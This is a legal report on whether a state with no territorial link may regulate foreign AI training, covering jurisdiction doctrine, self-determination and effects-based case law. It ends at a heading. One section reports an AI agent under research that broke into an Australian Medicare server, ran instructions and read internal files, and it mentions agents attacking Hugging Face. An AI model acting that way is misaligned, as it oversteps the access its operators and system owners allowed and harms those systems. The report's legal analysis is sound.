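# Can a state with no territorial connection to AI development regulate its global harms when the home states do not act?

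## The question and the rules on jurisdiction

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules for people and events, to judge cases about them and to compel obedience. Each state mostly governs only what happens inside its own borders. But the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), a text from the 2006 yearbook of its International Law Commission, describes jurisdiction over persons and acts abroad as increasingly common, and attributes this partly to the movement of people across borders and the growing number of multinational corporations.

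Large AI models fit poorly into a system of jurisdiction based on territory. A company incorporated in one state can carry out the training run (the computation that produces a model) in a second state, on chips from a third, and then deploy the model to customers in a hundred more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. It sorts the risks into malicious use, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control over a system; and systemic risks, such as disruption of labour markets. The resulting damage can easily spread beyond the state where the developer has its offices. For example, a pathogen designed with a model's help can cross borders regardless of the law in the state where the model was developed.

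Economists call a harm of this kind an externality because it falls on people who have no say in the activity. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists four reasons for states to govern AI together, including cross-border externalities and regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving a business to wherever the rules are weakest. But joint rules need agreement, and Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to write some of the practices into law. If the states closest to a developer do nothing, may a state that hosts neither the developer nor the data centre lawfully regulate the activity instead? If so, would it be justified in doing so? The second question is separate because a lawful rule can still be unfair to foreigners who never voted for the people who wrote it.

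### Points of contact and grades of connection

Six things can connect a state with an AI activity. The state may host a data centre, and a developer may split one training run over several of them. The developer may be incorporated in the state or have its head office there, and these may be two different states. Its engineers may be nationals of the state or work there. The companies that supply its chips or cloud computing may be based there. The developer may sell to users who live there. Finally, any harm may occur there.

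In this report, a *home state* is one where the training run takes place or where the developer is incorporated or based. One activity can have two or more home states. Cedric Ryngaert's *The Concept of Jurisdiction in International Law* uses the term *bystander state* for a state whose connection (*nexus*, in legal terms) is weaker than another's. The term fits a state with no connection at all equally well.

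Bystander states are not all in the same position, and four grades of connection matter for the argument:

- **Harm already suffered.** A model has failed, or someone has misused it, and people in the state have died or lost property.
- **Risk only.** Nothing has happened yet, but the state's population is among those whom an accident would hit.
- **A market link only.** The developer sells in the state, while the harm that worries its government would fall somewhere else or has nothing to do with those sales.
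- **No link at all.** The state has no sales, no supplier and no expected harm, and would be acting purely for others.

These grades can overlap, since most rich states are at risk and also have a market link. If a hazard really is worldwide, every state is at risk, so almost none falls in the last grade. Being at risk may help a bystander state show a connection, but it gives that state no special claim, because every other state has the same connection.

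### Making law, judging cases and enforcing

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three kinds, and a state can have one without the others. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) defines *prescriptive* jurisdiction as the authority to lay down legal norms. *Adjudicative* jurisdiction is the authority to decide competing claims, and *enforcement* jurisdiction is the authority to compel compliance or punish a breach. For example, a state with no territorial connection to AI development prescribes when its parliament forbids anyone, anywhere, to train a model above a certain size without an outside safety test. It adjudicates when its courts hear a claim against a foreign developer, and it enforces when its officials take a fine out of the developer's local bank account.

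Ryngaert points out that a state may be entitled to apply its law to a company even when its courts cannot hear the case because the company has no contacts there. European courts look mainly to where the defendant lives or has its seat, and the US Supreme Court requires a foreign company to be essentially "at home" in the forum before it must answer claims unrelated to its business there. The limits on enforcement are the strictest. A state can arrest a suspect who has entered its territory voluntarily, or seize property that is already there, but it may not send its police abroad unless the other state consents or a treaty or custom allows it. When Israeli agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann in Argentina, other states protested, even though few doubted what he had done.

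When people ask whether an outside state may regulate a training run, they are mostly asking about prescription, the state's legal authority to make the rule. Whether the rule would have any effect in practice is a separate question.

### The Lotus judgment and the Harvard draft

The modern law on prescription starts with a collision on the high seas off Mytilene. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days' imprisonment and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested that Turkey had no authority over him, and the two governments took the dispute to The Hague.

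France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it needed only the absence of a rule against it. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, agreed with Turkey on this point, writing that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot therefore be presumed". It also held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without a permissive rule. Within its own territory, however, a state may legislate and hold trials about acts abroad, with "a wide measure of discretion" limited only by specific prohibitions.

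That passage is weaker support for the bystander state than its fame suggests. Read broadly, it would let any state legislate for training runs anywhere unless the home state could find a prohibition, which would nearly settle the AI question in the bystander's favour. But the Permanent Court of International Justice also had a narrower ground for its decision: the offence had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the judges treated as equivalent to Turkish territory. The ship had sunk, eight Turkish citizens had died, and the suspect was in a Turkish port. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether a state with no connection to the event would have the same broad discretion, and they expressly left open whether the victims' nationality would have been enough by itself. The two governments had also agreed to ask the judges which principles Turkey had violated, a wording that favoured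 Turkey, though the judges thought the nature of international law led to the same approach.

Eight years later, a group of American lawyers proposed reversing the burden of proof. Harvard Research's *Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime* (1935) is a draft convention based on what national penal codes, court decisions and earlier treaties had in common. Under Article 2, the convention would define *and limit* a state's jurisdiction, and the drafters stated that this ruled out any claim beyond the listed grounds. A state would need a legal basis each time it applied its criminal law, which is roughly what France had argued without success.

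Scholars wrote the Harvard draft, and it covered only criminal law, but its approach seems to have prevailed. Ryngaert writes, with some caution, that since the draft the international community appears to have required a permissive principle before a state can lawfully exercise jurisdiction over a matter. He cites Judge Guillaume of the International Court of Justice, who wrote in 2002 that states ordinarily have no jurisdiction over crimes that foreigners commit abroad against other foreigners. Lawyers have applied the same principles to economic regulation, where heavy fines work much like punishment. A rule on AI training would probably be regulation of this kind.

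The outline of a research programme under Hannah Buxbaum and Thibaut Fleury Graff, held by the Peace Palace Library (2019), gives a different account of the last century. In that account, which starts from the *Lotus* discretion, states have used the discretion widely in legislation, in the courts and even in enforcement. The two accounts can be reconciled because states that reach abroad usually claim some link, however thin. For example, US prosecutors have pursued foreign companies for bribes paid abroad on the basis of a payment that passed through an American bank account. Such practice is good evidence that a slight connection can be enough, but much weaker evidence that a state needs none, because a government that believed in the full *Lotus* discretion would have little reason to look for a connection.

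The choice between the two readings matters most for a state with no link, and makes little difference to one that has already suffered harm, which has a link under either reading. Under the *Lotus* reading, a state with no link may legislate until someone shows a prohibition, whereas under the Harvard reading it has no basis for legislating unless one of the principles covers it.

### The permissive principles

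**Territoriality** gives a state jurisdiction over acts on its territory. When an act crosses a border, *subjective* territoriality gives jurisdiction to the state where the act began, and *objective* territoriality gives it to the state where the act was completed or took effect. Competition lawyers extended objective territoriality into the effects doctrine, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad if the effects at home are direct, substantial and foreseeable enough. Harvard Research called territoriality fundamental everywhere, and its Article 3 covers a crime committed "in whole or in part" on the territory, including an attempt from outside to commit one there. The attempt need not have caused any harm, but this does not help a state put at risk by a careless developer, because someone who attempts a crime is trying to bring it about.

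**Nationality** gives a state jurisdiction over what its citizens and companies do anywhere. Every state accepts this principle, although some use it far more than others. A developer that rents a data centre abroad therefore remains under the jurisdiction of the state where it is incorporated. A bystander state can also use the principle in a small way, by regulating its own citizens who work for foreign developers.

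**The protective principle** covers acts by foreigners abroad against a state's security, territorial integrity or political independence, and against its currency and official documents. In 1935 most states claimed it, and a few had misgivings. Under Article 7 of the Harvard Research draft, however, a state may not prosecute foreigners for exercising a liberty guaranteed by the law of the place where they acted. If a home state enacted a right to train models, the bystander state could not prosecute people for exercising that right there. It is much less clear whether mere silence in the home state's law amounts to such a guarantee.

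**Passive personality** is jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality. It is the most contested of these grounds. The Harvard drafters thought states could probably manage without it and gave it no article of its own.

**Universality** requires no link with the state. It depends on the gravity of the crime, and piracy is the classic case. In practice, as Ryngaert notes, states often wait until the suspect is on their territory. Under the classic rules only grave international crimes qualify, and careless AI training has not been recognised as one.

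Article 10 of the Harvard draft did extend universality to other crimes, but the prosecuting state first had to offer the suspect to the state where the act took place, and could go ahead only if that offer was not accepted. This is an early relative of *subsidiary jurisdiction*, in which a bystander state acts because the better-placed state has failed to. Article 10 would not help here, however, because the act also had to be an offence where it was committed. A bystander could prosecute when the home state had a law and left it unused, but not when the home state had never made careless training an offence.

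Set against the four grades of connection, the principles come out like this:

| The bystander's connection | Grounds it could try | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm already suffered | Objective territoriality, passive personality | The rule comes after the damage |
| Risk only | Effects doctrine, protective principle | No effect has occurred, and every state is in the same position |
| Market link only | Territoriality, over the sale | The training itself happens abroad |
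| No link at all | Universality, subsidiary jurisdiction | Careless training is not a universal crime, and default jurisdiction is not settled law |

### When several states have a claim

Several of these grounds can apply at once, to different states, and international law has no rule for ranking them. Ryngaert writes that nothing gives priority to the most interested state or the most affected one. Giving priority to the territorial state would be hard to apply, because several states can qualify. For a worldwide price-fixing cartel, the territorial state could be the one where the companies made the deal or any state where prices rose. It could likewise be the state with the data centre or any state where people were hurt in an AI accident.

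The Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential summary of US law published in 1987, proposed a "rule of reason" for conflicts of jurisdiction. Under this rule, a court or regulator with a valid ground for jurisdiction must still weigh the interests and connections of other states before applying its own law. The Restatement treated this as a requirement of international law. Ryngaert doubts that anyone can apply the rule objectively, since the state doing the weighing is also a party to the conflict, and judges tend to give their own state's interests a lot of weight.

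Because the rules do not rank connections, a home state cannot exclude other states merely because its own connection is the strongest, and a bystander does not gain a stronger claim merely because the home state has done nothing. The home state's inaction does not breach the rules on jurisdiction either. Article 17 of the Harvard Research draft makes explicit that a state need not use the authority it has. Some treaties do oblige states to prosecute or extradite, but those concern crimes such as torture and terrorism. If a home state does wrong by not regulating a developer, it must be because it breaches some other duty, such as the duty not to let serious harm to others arise from its territory.

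### An example with invented figures

An example helps to keep the arguments apart. All the numbers in it are made up, and they estimate nothing about any real system.

Home state H hosts a developer whose training run carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected loss, which is the probability times the cost, is $1 billion a year. H would bear a quarter of that loss, and B, a small bystander state, would bear a thousandth.

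| | Share of the loss | Loss if the accident happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 25% | $2.5 trillion | $250 million |
| B | 0.1% | $10 billion | $1 million |
| All other states | 74.9% | $7.49 trillion | $749 million |
| World | 100% | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

Precautions would cost $400 million a year. If, for simplicity, we assume that they remove the risk completely and that H's economy pays for them, the world as a whole gains $600 million a year, but H loses $150 million because it spends $400 million to save itself $250 million. The precautions would pay for themselves in H only if H bore at least 40% of the worldwide loss. A government in H that counts only its own citizens' losses could therefore rationally decline to regulate.

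B's expected loss is $1 million a year, and the rule it would like to impose would cost people in H 400 times as much. B's legal claim would be strongest after an accident, when a $10 billion loss would give it a solid ground for jurisdiction. But at these odds the chance of an accident is about 0.1% over ten years and about 1% over a century, so B will almost certainly remain at risk without being harmed.

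## The case against: no authority without a real connection

Some international lawyers would say that B may not regulate H's developer at all, however large the risk and even if H's government does nothing. The traditional argument is that states are equal, so B needs a real connection to the training run before it can regulate it. A newer argument is that the people of H have a right to live under laws they make themselves. On this argument, B could not regulate the developer even if it had a connection that most lawyers accept.

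### Sovereign equality and the genuine connection

States are legally equal, so B's parliament has no more authority over a data centre in H than H's parliament has over a factory in B. Ryngaert compares the rules on jurisdiction to traffic rules, and notes that most jurisdictional rules have traditionally been prohibitions that protect each state's sovereignty from the others.

The usual modern test comes from the American Law Institute's Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law (2018). Under section 407, customary international law lets a state make rules about a subject if the state has a genuine connection to it. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, explains that this requirement underlies the familiar principles of territory, nationality, security and universality. A new kind of connection could therefore become lawful, but only if enough states acted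 on it and accepted it as law, so B cannot create one by itself. The International Law Commission's 2006 text on extraterritorial jurisdiction has a similar formula, a valid interest based on a sufficient connection.

The Restatement does not define "genuine", which Ryngaert regrets. He doubts that every contact with a state's territory is enough, and questions the payments through American banks on which US prosecutors have relied. B's contact with the training run is weaker still, because no part of the run, not even a payment, takes place in B. Its only connection is the risk, which it shares with every other state. If risk were enough, nearly two hundred governments could each write safety rules for the same training run, and the developer would have to meet the strictest of them or break the law somewhere. On internet regulation, Ryngaert similarly thinks it unreasonable to expect a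 person to know the laws of all states and follow the strictest.

This is a good argument against treating risk alone as a connection, but it does not show that H's authority is exclusive. Several states can have a genuine connection at once, as they do with a worldwide cartel.

H would struggle to show that B is unlawfully intervening in its affairs. An intervention is unlawful only if it concerns matters that are for the other state to decide *and* uses coercion, and B would be giving orders to a company, not extorting anything from H's government. Evan Criddle, in *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024), wants much tighter limits on laws that reach abroad but doubts that this rule supplies them. An objection that B had usurped H's powers would assume that only H may regulate what happens in H, which is the point in dispute.

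H might also appeal to the 1987 Restatement's rule of reason and argue that even a state with a connection should hold back when its own interest is small. The 2018 version no longer presents the rule as a duty under international law, because states do not in practice treat case-by-case balancing as a legal requirement. Ryngaert agrees about the practice, having found only two decisions that support such a duty, a German one from 1982 on a foreign merger and the American *Empagran* judgment discussed below. He would still derive a duty of reasonableness from general principles such as proportionality and the prohibition on abuse of rights.

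It isn't clear that such a duty would help H. In the invented example, B's rule harms H far more than it benefits B, so the rule looks absurd if a court weighs only those two interests. But Ryngaert would also count the interests of the international community, and the rule leaves the world as a whole better off.

### Self-determination

Criddle's own argument rests on a right that belongs to peoples rather than governments. The two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966 share a first article under which all peoples may freely determine their political status and pursue their development. He reads it as protecting every nation, including those that were never colonies, and builds on it in four steps:

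- The citizens of a state are a people, and they alone are entitled to choose the laws that apply in its territory.
- Other states have a duty not to interfere with that choice.
- The right protects people from domination, meaning subjection to someone else's will, and a kind master is still a master. A law that benefits people in H would therefore still wrong them if B imposed it.
- B would not even have to enforce the law. People who know that a foreign law covers them may obey it out of fear of what could happen when they travel.

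On this view, B does wrong whenever it makes law for people in H who have not accepted it, even if B has a genuine connection. Criddle is suspicious of jurisdiction based on effects, the victim's nationality and the protective principle, because all three reach foreigners who had no say in the law.

He supports this with history. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel used "empire" for what lawyers now call prescriptive jurisdiction, and confined it to a nation's own territory and citizens. European governments mostly observed that limit among themselves, but not towards societies they refused to recognise as states. From the sixteenth century the Ottoman sultans granted privileges called capitulations, which eventually let French residents trade and make wills under French law and answer only to their own consuls. Western diplomats later used these as a model for treaties that exempted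 their citizens from local law in China and Japan. Criddle argues that when former colonies won recognition of self-determination at the United Nations, they were rejecting both this habit of making law for other people's countries and the occupation that often went with it.

Empires used extraterritorial law, but this history does not show that all extraterritorial law is imperial. The capitulations took foreigners out of the local legal system, whereas B would leave H's law in place and add a safety requirement. Criddle concedes that the modern practice involves no claim to sovereignty and no occupying army, and that poorer states have adopted such laws too, but he thinks the wrong of uninvited rule remains.

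His theory has exceptions. A state may regulate its own citizens abroad, and it may apply norms that the other people has accepted by treaty or through customary law. For example, the United States may prosecute a Liberian for torture committed in Liberia, because the prohibition of torture already binds Liberia.

Whether B could use the exception for accepted norms depends on how precisely H must have accepted them. Ireland-Piper (2026), in *Extraterritoriality, Climate Change, and National Security*, suggests that criminal laws against climate damage would probably qualify, given the danger to all life and the wide recognition of a right to a healthy environment. B could make a similar argument about a dangerous AI model. Nearly every government agrees that states should not allow serious harm to others from their territory, but far fewer have agreed that a training run above a certain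 size needs an outside test. Criddle's treatment of the EU's data protection law suggests that he would require the more specific agreement. He condemns the EU for applying its own version of privacy to companies abroad, even though most countries value privacy in some form. By that standard, B would have to wait until H had accepted something close to B's actual rule.

State practice is a serious problem for the theory as an account of existing law. Criddle himself reports that more than 130 countries have competition laws, and that many of these cover foreign companies' conduct abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritoriality and Self-Determination*, a reply to his article, points out that customary law comes largely from what states do and accept as law, a test that the International Law Commission restated in 2018. Each of the traditional grounds of jurisdiction has ample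 practice behind it. Criddle's rule contradicts this practice, and he deduces it from a general principle taken from decolonisation. Parrish (2023), in *Sovereignty, self-determination, and the duty to cooperate*, also looks to self-determination for limits. But the reply seems right that Criddle's rule is a proposal for what the law should become. The theory is stronger as an argument about legitimacy, because H's citizens would have no vote on B's rule.

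### Restraint in the US Supreme Court

The United States has applied its law abroad more than almost any other country, so its judges' refusals to do so are informative. American judges refused in three well-known cases, though not mainly because of international law.

**Empagran (2004).** In the 1990s, a group of drug and chemical companies, including Hoffmann-La Roche, BASF, Rhône-Poulenc and Daiichi, fixed the price of bulk vitamins around the world. In *The Great Global Vitamins Conspiracy*, Connor (2018) counts 16 interrelated cartels and calls them the largest international price-fixing schemes discovered in the late twentieth century. The legal scholar Ralf Michaels estimated that consumers worldwide overpaid by $7 billion, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*. The US Department of Justice opened a grand jury investigation in 1997. The United States and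 Federal Trade Commission told the judges that the investigation succeeded in 1999, when one of the companies entered an amnesty programme and exposed the rest.

Vitamin distributors in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama then sued in an American court, where antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. They had bought their vitamins outside the United States. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Peter Orszag filed a brief on their side, arguing that a global cartel weighs its worldwide profits against its worldwide penalties. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cartel overcharges Americans by $1 billion and everyone else by $3 billion. If only the Americans can sue, the cartel owes $3 billion in triple damages on $4 billion of overcharges, so it makes money even if it is certain to be caught, as long as other countries' penalties are weak. If every buyer can sue, it owes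 $12 billion. Letting foreign buyers sue also benefits Americans, because vitamins are easy to ship and a cartel that cannot keep prices high abroad will struggle to keep them high in the United States.

The American government nevertheless supported the companies in the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*, because it feared that the threat of worldwide damages would discourage cartel members from confessing. Foreign governments objected that their citizens would use American courts to get around the less generous remedies their own legislatures had chosen.

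In the US Supreme Court's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. et al. v. Empagran S. A. et al* (2004), all eight participating justices ruled against the foreign distributors who had sued. The statute at issue excludes most foreign commerce from American antitrust law, with exceptions for conduct that significantly harms imports, domestic commerce or American exporters. Justice Breyer, writing for six of the justices, held that the exception for domestic harm did not cover a foreign buyer whose loss was independent of that harm. He relied on the principle, quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2024), that courts should read ambiguous statutes "to avoid unreasonable interference with the sovereign authority of other nations."

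Breyer wrote that he could not tell whether the economists or the other side was right about deterrence, and that the answer was too uncertain to change the result. *United States Courts and the Optimal Deterrence of International Cartels*, a later economic analysis, also found the question difficult to resolve. The distributors tried again in 2005, arguing that high prices in America had kept their own prices high, but an appeals court held that this causal link was too indirect.

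*Empagran* gives B some support. The justices had no objection to American law protecting Americans from a foreign cartel, but they did object to its protecting foreigners from losses suffered elsewhere, which is the position of a state with no link at all. *National Courts, Global Cartels* also mentions earlier proceedings in Australia and Canada, among other places, so there were other governments' policies to respect. H has no rule for B to interfere with, unless H's decision not to regulate counts as one.

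**Morrison (2010).** Australian investors bought shares in National Australia Bank on an Australian exchange and lost money when the bank wrote down the value of a mortgage company it owned in Florida. They sued for securities fraud in New York. *Extraterritorial Effects of State Law* (2012) describes the two tests that lower courts had long used, under which American law applied if the wrongful conduct took place in the United States or had a substantial effect there. The Supreme Court rejected both tests. It found no sign in the securities statute that Congress meant it to apply abroad, and limited the statute to securities listed on American exchanges and other securities bought or sold in the United States.

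In *Kiobel* (2013), Nigerians living in the United States accused Dutch, British and Nigerian oil companies of helping Nigeria's government to attack and torture people in the Ogoni region. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain breaches of international law. The Supreme Court held that such claims must concern American territory strongly enough to overcome the presumption that statutes apply only within the United States. A foreign multinational's mere presence in the country was not enough.

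*Morrison* and *Kiobel* depend on the presumption against extraterritoriality, a rule for guessing what Congress intended. Judges assume that Congress legislates with domestic conditions in mind unless it clearly indicates otherwise. Ryngaert explains that courts apply the presumption whether or not there is a risk of conflict with foreign law, and that a separate rule of interpretation, from an 1804 case, covers conflicts with international law. If a statute cannot be read consistently with international law, American courts must still apply it, although the United States may be internationally responsible for the breach.

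The cases also show how much the presumption differs from a limit in international law. In *Morrison*, part of the alleged fraud took place in Florida, so the United States had an ordinary territorial ground for regulating it. Within a month of the decision, Congress passed a law meant to restore the two old tests for cases brought by the government. In *Kiobel*, the plaintiffs relied on prohibitions that bind every state, the kind of extraterritorial claim that Criddle's theory allows. *Empagran* comes closest to a statement about other countries' rights, and Ryngaert once counted it as support for a rule of international law. The Restatement, however, treats it as a way of interpreting American statutes.

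The three judgments are therefore decent evidence that judges in a powerful country see reasons for caution, but they do little to show that B lacks authority. If B's parliament wrote "anywhere in the world" into its AI law, courts would not need a presumption to determine what it intended.

### Two peoples without a say

The hardest objection to the self-determination argument is that people in B never agreed to the risk. *Extraterritoriality and Self-Determination* makes the general point that foreigners can damage a people's self-determination from outside, because the right covers economic, social and cultural development as well as lawmaking. When companies abroad fix prices, or hackers abroad interfere with an election, they limit what the people of the affected state can do with their own country. Transnational Litigation Blog argues that Criddle, who looks at the people an extraterritorial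 law binds, should also consider the people it protects.

In the AI case, Criddle's own premises strengthen the objection. If domination means living under someone else's power, even when that power does no damage, then people in B are arguably dominated already, because H's government and developer decide how much danger they live with and they have no vote in H. This would be true even if the accident probably never happens, just as Criddle's kind master still dominates though he never uses the whip. Regulation by B would put H's people under B's rule, but without it B's people would remain exposed to the risk H creates.

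A defender of H can reply that being harmed gives B a claim against H, but not authority over H's people. If a town upstream pollutes a river, the town downstream may demand that it stop, and perhaps that it pay, but may not write the upstream town's factory code. The difference matters because a claim lets H's voters choose how to meet it, which could be through licensing, strict liability or a ban on the largest training runs. Criddle relies on this distinction when he points states to the duty to prevent cross-border harm, and to *countermeasures*, in which an injured state suspends some of its own obligations until the wrongdoer complies.

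The reply works less well for a rare catastrophe than for a polluted river, where the damage is visible and money can repair much of it. Before the accident B may be unable to prove that H has breached anything, and afterwards no sum that H could pay might be enough. International courts also need H's consent to hear a case, and H may refuse. Criddle accepts that unilateral action is most defensible when the other state is unwilling or unable to stop the harm, though he still prefers countermeasures to legislation. If B followed that preference, it could restrict trade with H and hurt exporters who have nothing to do with AI, but it could not fine the one company that is creating the danger.

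Still, a claim that cannot succeed does not give B a right to govern, just as an unpaid debt does not give a creditor the right to run the debtor's household. The failure of B's claim most plausibly gives it a narrow power to protect itself against a specific danger until H deals with it. A general code for H's AI industry would be hard to justify this way.

Governments with very different ideas of danger could use even a narrow power. Resar and Scher-Zagier (2026) report in *Preliminary Objections to Extraterritorial Criminal Prosecutions* that authoritarian governments are leading a rapid growth in extraterritorial criminal law. Criddle's example is the Hong Kong national security law of 2020, under which the authorities charged Samuel Chu, an American citizen who ran an advocacy group in Washington. Chinese officials could say that his campaigning threatened public order at home. A rule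 that counted only death and physical destruction as danger would exclude that case, but each government would still decide for itself whether a foreign activity was dangerous enough.

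## The case from effects: harm or risk felt at home

Under the effects doctrine in competition law, enough damage in B is a sufficient connection by itself, even if the foreign company that caused it has never operated there. Courts developed the doctrine in cases about aluminium, insurance, wood pulp and computer chips. It works fairly well for an AI accident that has already hurt people in B, but it is much harder to apply to a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

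### From aluminium to computer chips

In 1931, aluminium producers from Canada and several European countries set up a Swiss company to hold down their output. Under a later agreement, members had to pay for exceeding their quotas, and sales to the United States counted towards the quotas. In *Alcoa* (1945), Judge Learned Hand held that American antitrust law covered this agreement among foreigners. He called it settled law that a state may impose liability for "conduct outside its borders that has consequences within its borders".

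Hand's test was narrower than that sentence. He saw that almost any limit on supply in Europe could affect American trade, and he assumed that Congress had not meant to cover agreements whose effects in America were unintended. He also assumed that an agreement intended to affect imports would be lawful if it had no effect on them. The test therefore required both intent and effect, but once the government proved intent, the Canadian producer had to prove that there was no effect.

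In *Hartford Fire* (1993), nineteen American states and many private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of conspiring with American insurers to cut back the liability cover available in the United States, including cover for pollution. The reinsurers answered that British law allowed their conduct. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that American law applied to foreign conduct that was meant to produce, and did produce, a substantial effect in the United States. The majority saw no true conflict with British law, because British law did not require the reinsurers to do anything that American law prohibited.

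That reasoning would help B. A developer in H can run a safety test that B demands without breaking any law in H, so under *Hartford Fire* the two states' laws do not conflict. They would conflict if, for example, B required the developer to give foreign inspectors a copy of the model and H banned the model's export.

The European Court of Justice was more cautious at first. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers in Finland, Canada, the United States and elsewhere had allegedly coordinated the prices they charged European customers. The court held that jurisdiction depended on where the companies implemented their agreement, and that they had implemented it in Europe by selling there. One of the court's advisers had urged it to adopt the effects doctrine openly, but the court left that question undecided.

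The implementation test requires some conduct inside the territory, usually a sale, while the effects test does not. Suppose foreign producers agree to stop selling to Europe. European prices rise, but the producers have arguably implemented nothing there. An AI developer with no European customers would be in a similar position if it lost control of a model that then damaged European hospitals.

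The European courts later accepted effects as a separate ground for jurisdiction. In *Gencor* (1999), a lower EU court upheld the European Commission's decision to block a merger of platinum businesses in South Africa, reasoning that the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. The Court of Justice approved this test in *Intel* (2017). The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for rebates and payments that kept computer makers from using a rival's chips, and Intel argued that its deals with the Chinese company Lenovo had too little to do with Europe. The judges held that probable effects were enough to meet the foreseeability requirement. To decide whether the effects were substantial, they considered Intel's whole strategy, so that a company could not escape jurisdiction by dividing its conduct into small pieces. They sent the case back to the lower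 court for other reasons.

The 1982 American antitrust statute at issue in *Empagran* sets a similar test, which requires a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect. B's best argument is therefore that an AI accident meets all three conditions. An Australian incident shows how this argument might work when the harm has already happened.

### The Medicare break-in

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then made the Medicare server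 run instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The company noticed the break-in only in August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It had begun the review after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. On 10 September it emailed a government inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

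News reports differ on what OpenAI was doing at the time. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) says the model was in training, while TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes an internal evaluation of the model's capabilities. Either way, the harm came from OpenAI's own work, not from a product it had sold to an Australian.

The effect was direct, since the agent's instructions ran on the Australian server with nobody in between. Whether it was foreseeable is more debatable. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, and it may have had no earlier case of this kind to learn from. But it had given an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet and a question about Australia. Dana McKay of RMIT University says in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles",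 which makes a break-in easier to foresee.

The effect was hardly substantial, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In a competition case, that might have defeated Australia's claim to jurisdiction. But criminal law does not generally require large damage, and a state can usually act if one element of the crime takes place on its territory. In 2001, an American court let prosecutors charge Aleksey Ivanov, who had hacked a Connecticut company's computers from Russia, partly because the effects occurred in the United States. Australia's territorial claim was at least as strong, because the computer belonged to its government.

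Australian law seems to cover the case as well. Section 15.1 of the Criminal Code, set out in the Attorney-General's Department's *15.1 Extended Geographical Jurisdiction Category A*, can apply to conduct wholly outside Australia if a result occurs in Australia, and the Code extends this rule to its computer offences. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, suggested unauthorised access to restricted data as a possible offence. He thought fault would be the harder problem. An AI agent cannot legally intend or know anything, so a prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge, even though nobody at the company had directed the agent to act as it did.

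Australia did not test any of this in court. Albanese had promised "legal consequences", but Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported in November that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime, were not investigating, and saw no need for further action at that stage. The government therefore never had to say which ground of jurisdiction it relied on. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI had apologised and would set up an Australian task force to prevent future attacks.

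On 10 November the Australian government announced mandatory safety and security standards for AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. An effect in Australia had prompted the standards, but The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says they would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate there. This is a condition of market access, which does not depend on the effects doctrine. The government also wants companies to train models in Australia, which would make the country a home state, because it believes local training would give the authorities more "access and influence".

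A parliamentary committee then published 46 recommendations, which do not change the law by themselves. The law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), says the committee wants independent evaluators to have the kind of access a developer's employees have. Companies that train models abroad might meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The government planned to bring its own standards to parliament in 2027.

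A government review has also suggested a new offence that would avoid Hattie's problem. A company would commit it if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the harm. If parliament applied section 15.1 to it, the offence would cover foreign developers whose models caused harm in Australia, but only after the harm had occurred.

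Regulating the danger in advance would be harder under the same section. The Attorney-General's Department explains that a "result" must be an element of the offence, so other consequences of the conduct do not count. An offence of simply training a large model without a safety test would not include any result in Australia, so section 15.1 would not cover a training run that took place entirely abroad, even if the model later killed Australians.

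Parliament could get around this by making "danger to people in Australia" an element of the offence. Ryngaert notes that the elements of a crime are essentially a matter for domestic law. But other states need not accept that a country has suffered an effect just because its parliament has defined one. International law also governs whether danger alone counts as an effect.

### Can a risk be an effect?

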